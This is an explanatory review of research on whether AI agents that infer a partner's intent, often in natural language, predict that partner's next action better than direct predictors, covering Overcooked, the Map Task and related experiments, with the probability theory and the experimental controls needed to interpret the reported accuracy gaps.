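# Inferring a partner's intent in language versus predicting their next action: the evidence and what accuracy gaps show

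## Two ways to predict what a partner will do next

An agent that works with a partner, such as a robot in a workshop or a program in a cooperative game, has to anticipate what the partner will do. It can predict the partner's next action directly from their past actions, or it can first infer the partner's goal and predict the action from that. Researchers have built both kinds of system, and several groups report that inferring the goal first leads to better predictions.

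Suppose two cooks share a small kitchen where one pot of onion soup has finished cooking and another still needs an onion. One cook, empty-handed, starts walking left towards the plates. The other cook is a computer program that has to choose between fetching a plate and fetching an onion. Given the last few seconds of play, a direct predictor outputs "move left", perhaps with a probability. An intent-mediated predictor outputs something like "wants to plate the soup, so will pick up a dish", so the program can fetch the onion. The prediction "move left" is enough for the program to keep out of its partner's way, but not to choose which item to fetch, because a cook heading for an onion crate in the same corner would have taken the same step.

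Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) describe a similar scene in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, but with the efficient roles reversed. The human is better placed to add the onion, and the program is better placed to plate the soup. A program that predicts its partner will act efficiently therefore keeps walking towards the dishes, even though the human has visibly set off for a plate, and both cooks end up going for one.

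The *partner* is the other party in the joint task, human or artificial. An *action* is a single step, such as moving one square left or picking up a dish. The *history* is the record of both parties' actions and the state of the kitchen so far. An *intent* is what the partner is currently trying to achieve, such as plating the soup, and it usually takes several actions to carry out. *Direct prediction* uses the history to predict the partner's next action without stating an intent. *Intent-mediated prediction* first infers the intent from the history, then uses both to predict the next action. Probabilistic versions average over the possible intents.

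Carroll and colleagues trained a network on recordings of people playing. It takes a description of the kitchen and returns a probability for each possible action. This is direct prediction because the network never outputs the player's aims, though its hidden layers may still carry information about them.

Several intentions can lead to the same action, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Too many cooks*. For example, pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so watching someone mix batter doesn't show which they are making (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*). Knowing a partner's plan may also not be enough to predict their next action. Albrecht and Stone (2017) point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that a plan often fixes only a rough order of steps, so it may yield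 a set of possible actions without showing which comes next. For example, a cook who wants to plate the soup can walk round the counter on either side.

Predictions can also cover different amounts of behavior. "Pick up a dish" and "move left" can both describe what the partner will do next, but if the dish is four squares away, picking it up takes several moves. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, call the longer unit a skill and the shorter one a primitive action. A comparison of the two ways of predicting has to score both on the same unit; otherwise it compares answers to different questions.

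Authors draw these lines in different places, and a paper's title is a poor guide to which kind of prediction it uses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, built an "intention predictor" that outputs a string of moves, such as "right, right, up". In the terms used here, that is direct prediction over several steps, and the human watching the screen infers that the other cook is heading for the top-left pot. *Resonating Minds* (2021) has one layer for goals (which soup to work on) and another for intentions, which are high-level actions such as picking an item up or handing it over. Some of those "intentions" are closer to actions than to an intent like "plate the soup".

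### The test kitchen

Many of the studies use a game that Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, and it goes by the same name. Two cooks move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook has six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Carroll and colleagues scored 400-step games on five floor plans, which pose different difficulties. The cooks keep colliding in Cramped Room, while in Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone, so they need a joint strategy.

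The game suits this subject because a researcher can log every move, count correct predictions, and record the team's score in the same session. But the basic game has only one recipe, so the overall goal is clear and the only uncertainty is which of a few jobs the partner has taken on. The cooks also have no way to talk. Variants loosen both restrictions. Wang, Wu and colleagues use kitchens in which cooks chop and combine several ingredients, and *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds four different soups, pots that catch fire, and a chat window.

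### Where the idea comes from

Both routes are much older than language models. Albrecht and Stone trace the direct route to "fictitious play", a 1951 procedure in which each player models the other by how often the other has chosen each move. The intent route comes from goal and plan recognition, which dates back to the 1970s and was used early on in dialogue systems. It also comes from research on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use those attributions.

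Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, state the recognition problem in its standard form. The recogniser receives a description of how the world works, a starting state, a finite list of candidate goals and an ordered sequence of observed actions, possibly with gaps. It returns a ranking of the goals or a probability for each. One common method is *inverse planning*. The program calculates how sensible the observed actions would be for someone pursuing each goal, then shifts probability towards the goals for which they make sense. Wang, Wu and colleagues infer sub-tasks in the kitchen this way, without using language.

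The weak point was that somebody had to write down the possible goals, and often the plans that lead to them. Albrecht and Stone describe that job as tedious and the resulting libraries as liable to be incomplete. Language models can generate the candidates instead. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking system in which a language model proposes plausible dishes from what the person has said and done, then adds and drops candidates as the cooking goes on, so the robot needs no menu in advance. Gusmão and colleagues argue that recognising goals is closer to what language models do well than planning is. A planner has to produce a valid sequence of actions from scratch, whereas a recogniser only has to judge, from general knowledge of the world, how well a given sequence fits each goal.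 Their argument gives a reason to expect the approach to work but does not show that it works.

### Three jobs for language

"Inferring intent in language" can describe at least three arrangements, and claims about it often run them together.

Sometimes the partner's own words serve as evidence of their intent. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that is asked for "the red key" when several keys are red. A language model estimates how likely that request would be under each plan the person might have, and the assistant combines these estimates with the person's movements to assign probabilities to their possible goals. If such a system outperforms one that only observes movements, the simplest explanation is that the partner's words gave it extra information. That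 result wouldn't show whether an agent gains by putting its own inferences into words.

In other systems the partner may be silent, and the agent writes out the intent it infers in ordinary language instead of representing it as a category code or a hidden vector. This is *verbalised intent*. An early example is *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which translates the state of the Overcooked kitchen into sentences. A language model then writes an analysis that includes a guess at the teammate's intention, and picks a job for itself. The program later checks the guess against what the teammate did. In *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the agent writes several hypotheses about another player's strategy or goal and predicts that player's behaviour from each one separately. A correct prediction raises a hypothesis's value and a wrong one lowers it. Once that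 value passes a set threshold, the agent plans around the hypothesis until its predictions start to fail.

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOM2VEC* that describing a partner in a sentence tends to commit the agent to one estimate when several are still possible. They instead train a model to describe the partner with ten continuous vectors, which can represent a mix of possibilities. The objection is stronger against a single sentence than against language in general, since the agent built by Cross and colleagues keeps several written guesses at the same time.

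The third and most modest use of words is to name categories. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) train a network to output a probability for each intention in a fixed set, such as picking up an onion from the onion pile. The training labels come from the game. Renaming that category "concept 7" would not change the network's predictions.

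If a language model replaces the network, the name can matter, because the model reads it. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded pairs of people who cooperated by text message to redraw a route on a map. Afterwards, each participant reviewed the actions and chose the partner's intent from five options, including "Waiting for more information" and "Misunderstood or misaligned". These options describe the partner's understanding more than the partner's goal, so "intent" here means something different from "plate the soup". The map task also shows how easily the jobs mix, because the partner's messages are evidence and the answer is a category expressed in words.

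To test whether the wording itself helps, an experimenter would have to keep the inferred intent the same and change only its form, giving the predictor a sentence in one condition and a bare code in the other.

### Three things to measure

Studies of partner prediction report up to three quantities:

- *Intent accuracy* is the share of cases in which the inferred intent matches the label.
- *Action accuracy* is the share of cases in which the predicted next action matches what the partner did.
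- *Team outcome* is what the pair achieves together: task success, score, time taken or duplicated work.

"Intent beats action prediction" means something different for each of the two ways to predict. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model names the right intent 70% of the time and the right next action 50% of the time. This shows only that the intent question was easier for that model, perhaps because it had fewer options or because one label covered most of the cases. It doesn't show whether knowing the intent would have improved the action forecasts. Chen and colleagues avoid this confusion by treating the prediction of a person's next behaviour and of their mental model as separate tasks.

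Testing whether inferring a partner's intent improves action prediction requires comparing the action accuracy of a predictor that uses an intent with that of one that does not, at the same moments and with the same set of possible actions. The source of the intent also matters, because some experiments give the predictor an *oracle intent*, meaning the partner's true or annotated intent, which a deployed system would not have. An improvement with an oracle intent shows that knowing the intent is useful, but not whether an agent can infer it well enough to benefit.

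A team-outcome measure compares whole agents, one that infers intents and another that predicts actions or has no model of its partner, by how much soup each agent's team serves. The result depends on more than prediction, because the agent also has to choose a job that fits its partner's, drop what it was doing, and cross the room without blocking anyone. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a case where all of this goes well, in which the agent predicts that the human will deliver the finished soup and so prepares onions for the next pot.

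The three quantities can easily differ. In the example of the cook walking towards the plates, the program may infer the right intent, "plate the soup", but wrongly predict "move left" when the partner steps up to avoid a collision. Or it may predict the step left correctly while wrongly inferring that the partner wants an onion. Some action scores also cover only part of what a partner does. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports a partner-prediction score alongside the team's returns, and obtains the predicted action by comparing the partner's current position with its position in a forecast of the next state. This method captures movement, but it cannot distinguish a cook who stands still from one who drops an onion in the pot, because neither changes position.

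The program can also get both the intent and the action right and still carry on towards the plates, so that two cooks arrive for one dish. Goel and colleagues count this failure separately from the score. Their "belief-action gap" is the share of decisions at which the agent has correctly identified its partner's current skill and still starts or continues a skill that does not complement it.

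## When an inferred intent can improve a prediction, and when it cannot

Intent-mediated prediction rests on an identity from probability theory. Write $h$ for the history, $a$ for the partner's next action and $z$ for an intent. Then

$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_z p(a \mid z, h)\, p(z \mid h).$$

The left side is the probability of an action given everything observed so far, which a direct predictor estimates in a single step. On the right, $p(z \mid h)$ is the probability that the partner has intent $z$, and $p(a \mid z, h)$ is the probability of the action if they do. The sum is over all possible intents. Suppose the program assigns probability 0.8 to "plate the soup" and 0.2 to "add an onion", and a cook steps left with probability 0.9 under the first intent and 0.1 under the second. The probability of a step left is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

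The prediction $p(a \mid z, h)$ uses the history as well as the intent because an intent alone rarely determines the next step. "Concept bottleneck" image classifiers have the same problem. They first identify readable features, such as whiskers and a tail, then predict "cat" from those features alone. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) notes that the chosen concepts limit such a model's accuracy, and describes variants that pass extra information around the concepts.

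As the partner acts, Bayes' rule updates the intent probabilities:

$$p(z \mid h, a) = \frac{p(a \mid z, h)\, p(z \mid h)}{\sum_{z'} p(a \mid z', h)\, p(z' \mid h)}.$$

The update multiplies each intent's current probability by how likely the observed action was under that intent, then rescales the results to sum to one. If both intents start at 0.5, a single step left raises "plate the soup" to 0.9. If the onion crate stands in the same corner as the plates, the step is equally likely under both intents, so the probabilities do not change.

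The term $p(a \mid z, h)$ appears in both equations, so a bad model of how people carry out an intent makes both the inference and the forecast less accurate. The update also assumes that the partner keeps the same intent, which is false once a cook delivers one soup and starts another. Goel and colleagues assume a fixed skill only within a short window of recent steps, and they start each window from a count of the skills the partner seems to have completed.

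### Why an ideal direct predictor cannot lose

A predictor that knew $p(a \mid h)$, the true probability of each action $a$ given the history $h$, would gain nothing from an intent inferred from $h$, because it would already have all the information used to infer that intent. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write as $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $t$ is any function. If $X$ is the history, $Y$ the next action and $t$ the inference of an intent, then the intent can't carry more information about the action than the history does. Sampling the intent at random from a language model doesn't change this, since the random draws have nothing to do with the partner.

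Real predictors are not ideal, and the inequality does not account for how hard information is to extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them. The paper therefore defines information relative to the family of predictors an observer can use, as the reduction in the best achievable prediction loss once the observer sees $X$. Under that definition, decryption creates usable information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point about language models, whose internal representations of a sentence contain no more information than the sentence itself but are much more useful to a program that takes them as input.

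A predictor that first infers intent can beat a real direct predictor given the same history, but only because the direct predictor failed to use some of the information in that history. The size of a reported gain therefore depends partly on how good the direct predictor was.

### Four places a gap can come from

The inequality applies only to intents computed from the history. If the partner says "I'll get the plates", or an annotator supplies the label, the predictor gets information that the history did not contain. Annotators who watched the whole session may even have seen the action that the predictor has to predict. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (2026) tested how much a known goal helps a model predict how people will walk during daily activities. Giving the model the position of the true goal cut its error by 68% when people were slowing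 down and by 30% when they were turning, with smaller gains when they were speeding up or walking steadily. People slow down because they are arriving, so the goal position roughly marks where they will stop.

To control for speech, the experimenter gives the direct predictor the same words. To control for an oracle intent, the experimenter replaces the label with one the program infers from the history available at that moment.

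Designers often train the intent-mediated system on intent labels and the direct one on actions alone, so the intent-mediated system gets extra training information. Worked examples in a prompt count as labels too. Learning theorists study the effect of extra labels as a problem in its own right. *CoT Information* (2025) considers a learner that trains on intermediate steps as well as answers but is tested only on the answers. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares how many examples a learner needs with and without the steps.

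The control here is a direct predictor that learns from the same intent labels as a side task but does not use an inferred intent to predict the action. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports such a control for inferring an agent's goal from part of its path. With half the path visible, the plain model predicted the right goal 31.5% of the time, and adding the extra labels did not change this. The structured model reached 36.3%. It beat the extra-label control by 1 to 10 points, depending on how much of the path was visible, and by up to 14 points on agents absent from training. The labels alone explain almost none of that lead. These figures are for predicting goals, not actions.

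A language model that writes a sentence about its partner before answering does more computation than one that answers immediately. Current models are transformers, which use a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so they have to write intermediate tokens to work through a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove that on such serial tasks, replacing a model's reasoning with filler or a repeat of the question lowers its accuracy to the level that a fixed number of passes can reach. Filler sometimes helps on other problems. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.6% on problems that require adding two recalled facts when 50 counting tokens were placed between the question and the answer.

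An experiment on whether inferring intent improves prediction needs two controls. In the first, the model writes filler of the same length as the inferred intent, which shows how much the extra passes through the model help by themselves. In the second, the model is allowed to reason at equal length about the partner's next move but isn't told to name an intent. This shows whether intents are more useful than whatever else the model would have written. Someone then has to read that reasoning, because a model that mentions the partner's goal unprompted has switched to the condition that infers intents.

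Theory gives little reason to expect much from the computation involved in writing one sentence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that intermediate steps extend a transformer's power only slightly if their number grows with the logarithm of the input length, but add a clear new ability if it grows in proportion to the input. A one-line intent is about as long after 400 moves as after ten. These results describe what happens as inputs grow, so a sentence might still help on histories as long as those people test. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports benefits only on benchmarks that are inherently serial, and it isn't obvious that predicting a cook's next action is an inherently serial task. Tracking who has picked up what over a long game might be, but most of that work is already done if the program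 receives the current state of the kitchen.

An intermediate step can also help when the training data rarely covers a question and its answer together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of asking a model for the climate of France's capital. Pages about countries name the capital and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages do both, so a model does better if it first produces "Paris". This is the same decomposition, with an intermediate variable $B$ that carries all the influence of $A$ on $C$: $P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$.

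Prystawski and colleagues trained small language models on samples from ten artificial networks of 100 variables. When each sample showed only a cluster of neighboring variables, generating intermediate variables first gave better estimates than direct prediction for pairs the model had never seen together. This advantage mostly disappeared when samples contained nearly all the variables. Direct prediction was also nearly perfect for pairs that did occur together in the clustered training data. Generating an equal number of irrelevant variables first didn't help, so the advantage didn't come from the extra computation.

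If the result carries over to Overcooked, stating the intent should help a general language model more than a network trained on thousands of recorded games. The language model's training text contains a great deal about what cooks want and how people go about getting it, but probably very little that pairs a log of Overcooked moves with the next move. Stating the intent could connect what the model learned separately about goals and how people pursue them. The network was trained directly on histories paired with next moves, so it should gain little. This is an extrapolation from toy networks, but an experimenter can test it by checking whether the gain shrinks as the direct predictor trains on more recorded play.

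A model may score higher on intents than on actions only because intents are easier to guess. The gap also changes during a session. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026), goal accuracy rose from 67.2% after a quarter of an episode to 81.4% after three quarters. Accuracy on individual steps followed a different course, because early in an episode the next action often belongs to an activity already under way and is easy to guess. An evaluator could therefore get a wide or a narrow gap from the same system by choosing when to stop the recording. Scoring both predictors on the same actions controls for this. A study that reports both intent and action accuracy should also give the *majority baseline* for each, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label.

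### What a wrong intent costs

Suppose a program infers one intent and predicts the action from it. Let $q$ be its intent accuracy, $r$ its action accuracy when the intent is right, and $s$ its action accuracy when the intent is wrong. Then

$$\text{action accuracy} = q\,r + (1-q)\,s.$$

With invented figures of $q = 0.8$, $r = 0.7$ and $s = 0.2$, accuracy is 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.60, five percentage points above a direct predictor at 0.55. The break-even intent accuracy is $(0.55 - s)/(r - s) = 0.35/0.5 = 0.70$, below which the direct predictor is more accurate. In an oracle experiment, $q$ is set to 1, so the same intent-based predictor would reach 0.70. Its gain over the direct predictor would be fifteen points, three times the deployed system's gain.

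The result depends heavily on $s$, which studies seldom report. If the predictor uses the history and partly ignores an intent that doesn't fit it, $s$ might be 0.4, which raises the result to 0.64 and lowers the break-even point to 0.50. Where different intents begin with the same step, as with the pancakes and muffins, $s$ is close to $r$, so naming the wrong intent reduces action accuracy only slightly. Two systems with equal intent accuracy can therefore differ considerably in action accuracy.

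The safer way to estimate $r$ is to run the real system and split its action predictions by whether its inferred intent matched the label. An oracle experiment averages over every moment, including those where the program would have got the intent wrong, and the action may well be harder to predict at those moments too.

A robotics experiment gives a rough idea of how much a system can come to rely on an intent. *Act with Intent* (2026) concerns a robot arm's own intent, not a partner's. The arm succeeded on 85.5% of simulated tasks with its inferred intent and on 45.5% when that intent was replaced by zeros. A baseline that had learned only actions succeeded on 61.5%. Zeros aren't the same as a wrong intent, so 45.5% is only loosely comparable to $s$. Still, a predictor that has learned to rely on intents can do worse without a good one than a predictor that never used them.

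Chained classifiers in other fields face the harsher case where $s$ is zero. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) describes a system that makes three decisions in a row, and an example counts as correct only if all three are right. The system got 71.7% of 1,321 examples right. Improving the later stages could not fix the 19.6% of its errors that began at the first decision.

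### What committing to one intent costs

The decomposition sums over intents, whereas the program in the cascade example picked one and dropped the rest. An example in Mitchell's textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* shows the difference. Three hypotheses have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In kitchen terms, the first might be "fetch a plate", which implies action A, a step left. The other two, "fetch an onion" and "deliver the soup", both imply action B, a step right. A program that commits to the most probable intent predicts A and is right 40% of the time, while one that sums over the intents predicts B and is right 60% of the time. Mitchell adds that no method with the same hypotheses and prior knowledge can do better on average than the weighted sum.

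The loss appears only when several less likely intents lead to the same action and the leading intent leads to a different one. Once the leading intent's probability passes 0.5, both programs choose the same action, at least if each intent fully determines the action. Committing to one intent therefore loses the most accuracy early on, before the partner has done much, which is also when a forecast would be most useful.

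An agent that waits until it is sure of a person's goal can be slow to help. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people steer a robot arm to pick up a bite of food while the robot inferred which bite they wanted. One system helped only once its confidence in a single goal passed a threshold. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that threshold, and it helped only 31% of the time. A second system weighed all the goals by their probabilities and chose movements that served several at once, such as bringing the fork closer to the whole plate. People reached their goals faster with the second system and used the joystick less. In a gift-wrapping task, where person and robot worked on separate boxes, people using the second system spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often. Total completion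 times were mixed, however, because a robot that has settled on one goal can use a better-optimized motion planner.

Sivakumaran and colleagues likewise object that verbalised intents commit to one estimate, but a program can write several guesses and weight each one. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, have a language model write four hypotheses about what a person is thinking. After each action, the model rates how likely that action was under each hypothesis, choosing from six phrases that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program turns the ratings into weights, and when a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it resamples, which discards the weak ones. The method in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025)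 lists every combination of goals and beliefs with its weight.

The weights help only if the last step uses them. Kim and colleagues condense the hypotheses into one weighted prose summary, which the model reads before answering the questions. On a benchmark about people searching a house for objects, adding these summaries raised accuracy on questions about beliefs but lowered it on questions about goals for all four general-purpose models tested. On goals, GPT-4o fell from 39.8% to 37.8% and Llama 3.3 70B from 42.9% to 27.6%. The summaries may have caused the drop, or the hypotheses may have dealt mostly with beliefs, as they do in the paper's printed example. Either way, weighted hypotheses in language look better in principle than they did in practice on these goal questions.

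### Two systems that compute the terms

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment*, present TALP, which uses a language model only to set the starting probability of each intent. The teammate supplies a phrase such as "go to the bottom-left". The language model scores how similar the phrase is to a stored description of each possible intent, and TALP rescales the scores to sum to one. The assistant built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead scores how likely the words would be under each goal.

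TALP gets its action probabilities without language. Before deployment, Wu and colleagues train a varied population of artificial teammates for each intent and compress each population into a single policy, which gives the probability of any action in any state under that intent. During play, TALP multiplies together the probabilities of the teammate's observed actions under each intent. It follows a general-purpose policy until the entropy (spread) of the probabilities it assigns to the intents falls below a threshold, then commits to a policy trained for the most likely intent.

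In Overcooked, TALP earned an average reward of 43.9 with no words from the teammate, 45.4 with vague words and 49.2 with precise ones. The best rival without words earned 39.1, so roughly half of TALP's ten-point lead was there without any language, and the rest came from the extra information in the teammate's words. As a control, Wu and colleagues gave the rivals the same language, and none earned more than 39.3. But the rivals seem to have been unable to use it. In a simpler grid game, one of them dropped from 0.459 to 0.160 when precise language was added, which suggests that it couldn't interpret the words in the form it was given. All of these figures measure team outcomes, so they don't show whether TALP predicts actions better.

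*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that relies more on a language model. A person and the robot take turns placing nine colored pieces in a small three-dimensional grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures. The robot considers four candidate pictures for the person and starts with a probability of 0.25 on each. For every candidate, a language model predicts what a person with that picture would plausibly do. A second call compares those predictions with what the person has done so far, and the robot uses the resulting compatibility score in place of $p(a \mid z, h)$ in Bayes' rule. Goel and colleagues instead use the probability that the agent's own low-level controller would take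 the partner's action. This takes less computation than calling a language model but assumes that the partner carries out a skill much as the agent would.

Five graduate students tried the construction robot. They needed an average of 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 with a version that kept no estimate of the person's picture. A third robot, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 10.2 steps, but four of the five people gave up on it, so that figure isn't the average number of steps needed to finish. A typical session allowed two updates, and the average probability assigned to the correct picture rose after each one.

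With five people, a difference of 1.2 steps is suggestive at most. Access to speech doesn't explain the difference, because both language-model versions could talk with the person. But the full system also made extra model calls to simulate the person under each of the four pictures, and Mangalindan and colleagues had no version that used the same amount of computation to predict the person's next placement directly.

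## Comparisons on recorded behaviour

An experimenter can pause a recording of behaviour at any moment, give several predictors the same history and score them against what the partner did next. A predictor that uses an intent can still score higher only because it had extra information, extra training labels, more computation or an easier task. Studies differ in how many of these explanations they rule out.

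### Predicting the next move in the Map Task

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing the claim directly. Their dataset, ALMANAC, records 25 pairs of people doing the Map Task, which social scientists have used since at least 1991. One person, the Guide, has a map with landmarks and a route. The other, the Follower, has a similar map with no route and one landmark in the wrong place. The two type messages to each other while the Follower tries to reproduce the route using a brush, an eraser, an undo button and a reset button. The Guide could watch the drawing in progress in 13 pairs but saw only their own map in the other 12. Sessions lasted 28 minutes on average, and about two thirds of the finished drawing lay on the correct route.

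The 50 participants took 2,987 actions, and each person annotated their own actions straight after the session. They recorded what the pair was trying to do, what they thought the other person understood, and what drove their own action, and they explained the action in their own words. Chen and colleagues call the whole set of answers a mental model. Of these answers, what drove the action comes closest to an intent, closer than the "partner intent" label. Its options included "Executing an agreed-upon plan" and "Repairing a mistake or misunderstanding".

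Chen and colleagues gave four general-purpose language models the rules, the map as a grid of coordinates, a short profile of the participant and the history so far. The models had to predict whether the person would next send a message, draw, erase, undo or reset, and what the message or drawing would contain. There were four main settings:

- *History only* is direct prediction. The prompt asks for the action first and a short rationale afterwards, so the rationale comes too late to help.
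- *Annotated mental model* adds the participant's own annotation, which is an oracle intent.
- *Chain of thought* has the model write a rationale from the history, then predict the action from that rationale.
- *Predicted mental model* has the model infer the participant's mental model from the history, then use it to predict the action. This is intent-mediated prediction as a deployed system would have to do it.

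A fifth setting combines chain of thought with the annotation. The Guide can only send messages, so every model predicted its action type perfectly, and only the Follower's results are informative. Each cell in the table below gives action-type accuracy when the Guide could see the drawing, followed by accuracy when the Guide could not.

| Model | History only | Annotated mental model | Chain of thought | Predicted mental model | Chain of thought and annotation |
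|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.59 |

The annotated mental models raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the eighth. Most of the gains were small. GPT-5.5, for example, rose from 0.56 to 0.58 and from 0.59 to 0.61. Only Llama's seven-point rise stands out. The results come from six test sessions.

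It isn't clear how much the annotation revealed about the target action. Chen and colleagues describe it as the participant's mental model "before the target action", which could mean the annotation of the target action itself or of the action before it. Knowing that someone is about to repair a mistake is much more informative than knowing that they have just repaired one, because it narrows the options to erasing, undoing or sending a correction.

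The annotations did not consistently help the models predict the content of the actions. When the Guide could see the drawing, Llama's drawing score fell from 0.57 to 0.46 and Claude's fell from 0.45 to 0.43. When the Guide could not see it, Llama's score rose from 0.45 to 0.56 and Claude's rose from 0.44 to 0.53. However, the drawing score may not measure prediction. Predicted strokes score higher the closer they lie to the "ground-truth route", a phrase the paper also uses for the route the Follower is supposed to reproduce. If it means the same thing here, a model scores well by drawing the correct route, even where the real Follower went wrong.

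The largest improvement reported in the paper's text comes from a misreading of its own table. The text says that the similarity between GPT-5.5's predicted Follower messages and the real ones "rises from 0.17 to 0.38 with mental model input", but both figures in the table come from runs with the annotated mental model. Adding the annotation lowered similarity from 0.32 to 0.17 when the Guide could see the drawing and raised it from 0.36 to 0.38 when the Guide could not. The 0.17 may be a copying error, since GPT-5.5's other four settings all scored between 0.29 and 0.34 when the Guide could see the drawing, and the same row also gives 0.17 for a different score based on word overlap.

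### Does naming the mental model beat thinking about the action?

The paper's appendix has the comparison that bears most directly on the claim. The eight figures for each setting average 0.51 for history alone, 0.53 for chain of thought, and 0.54 for both the predicted and the annotated mental models. The predicted mental model can't contain information about the Follower that the history lacks, so its three-point gain over history alone must come from better use of the history.

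Chain of thought also lets the model write before it answers, and neither it nor predicting the mental model first was consistently better. Predicting the mental model did better in three comparisons, chain of thought did better in three, and two were ties. The difference varied even for Claude alone, which scored four points higher with a predicted mental model than with chain of thought in one condition and four points lower in the other. Claude's increase from 0.47 to 0.60 accounts for more than half of the total gain from predicting a mental model over using history alone. Excluding that increase, the average gain is 1.3 points.

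Chain of thought is an imperfect control, with flaws that could bias the comparison either way. Chen and colleagues didn't match the length of the two kinds of text, and a rationale for the next action can easily mention what the person is trying to do. But the experiment rules out the other explanations fairly well, because the prompted models received no extra training on intent labels and every setting had to answer the same question. It provides weak evidence that writing something first helps a little, and no real evidence that the text needs to be a mental model.

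The action to be predicted may have leaked into the first stage. The paper's published prompt for inferring mental models includes the participant's current action and asks what lay behind it. Chen and colleagues write that the two-stage setting works from the observed history, so they presumably removed the action there. If the first stage's input had included the action, the gains would probably have been much larger.

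Some of the gains may also reflect safer guessing. Qwen's accuracy with a predicted mental model rose from 0.46 to 0.50 when the Guide could see the drawing, but its recall fell from 0.34 to 0.27, apparently because it predicted common actions more often and missed more of the rare ones. Recall here appears to give each action type equal weight, so a model that always guessed one type would score 0.20 or 0.25, depending on whether anyone used the reset button.

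Chen and colleagues give no majority baseline, but their counts allow a rough one. If Followers wrote half of the messages in the test sessions, always guessing "message" would be right about 45% of the time when the Guide could see the drawing and 39% when the Guide could not. On that assumption, when the Guide could see the drawing and the models had only the history, Qwen was barely better than a constant guess and Llama was slightly worse. With accuracy that low, almost any prompt could have helped.

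Training a direct predictor made a bigger difference than most of the prompts. After fine-tuning on the 19 training sessions, Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, reached 0.56 in the first condition and 0.54 in the second. Its score in the first condition equals that of GPT-5.5 with history alone and is higher than the larger Qwen model's in every setting. Chen and colleagues report no fine-tuned version that uses mental models, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the benefit of mental models shrinks after training on recorded sessions.

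### Working out which object someone wants

An older experiment found much larger gains from inferring intent. It used *HandMeThat* (2023), a benchmark of text-based household scenes in which a person does some chores and then makes an ambiguous request to a robot for help. In one example, the person takes a document from a cabinet, puts it in a box on the sofa and says, "Please give me the dusty one." The room is full of dusty things, but the right answer is a dusty document, because the person seems to be boxing up documents.

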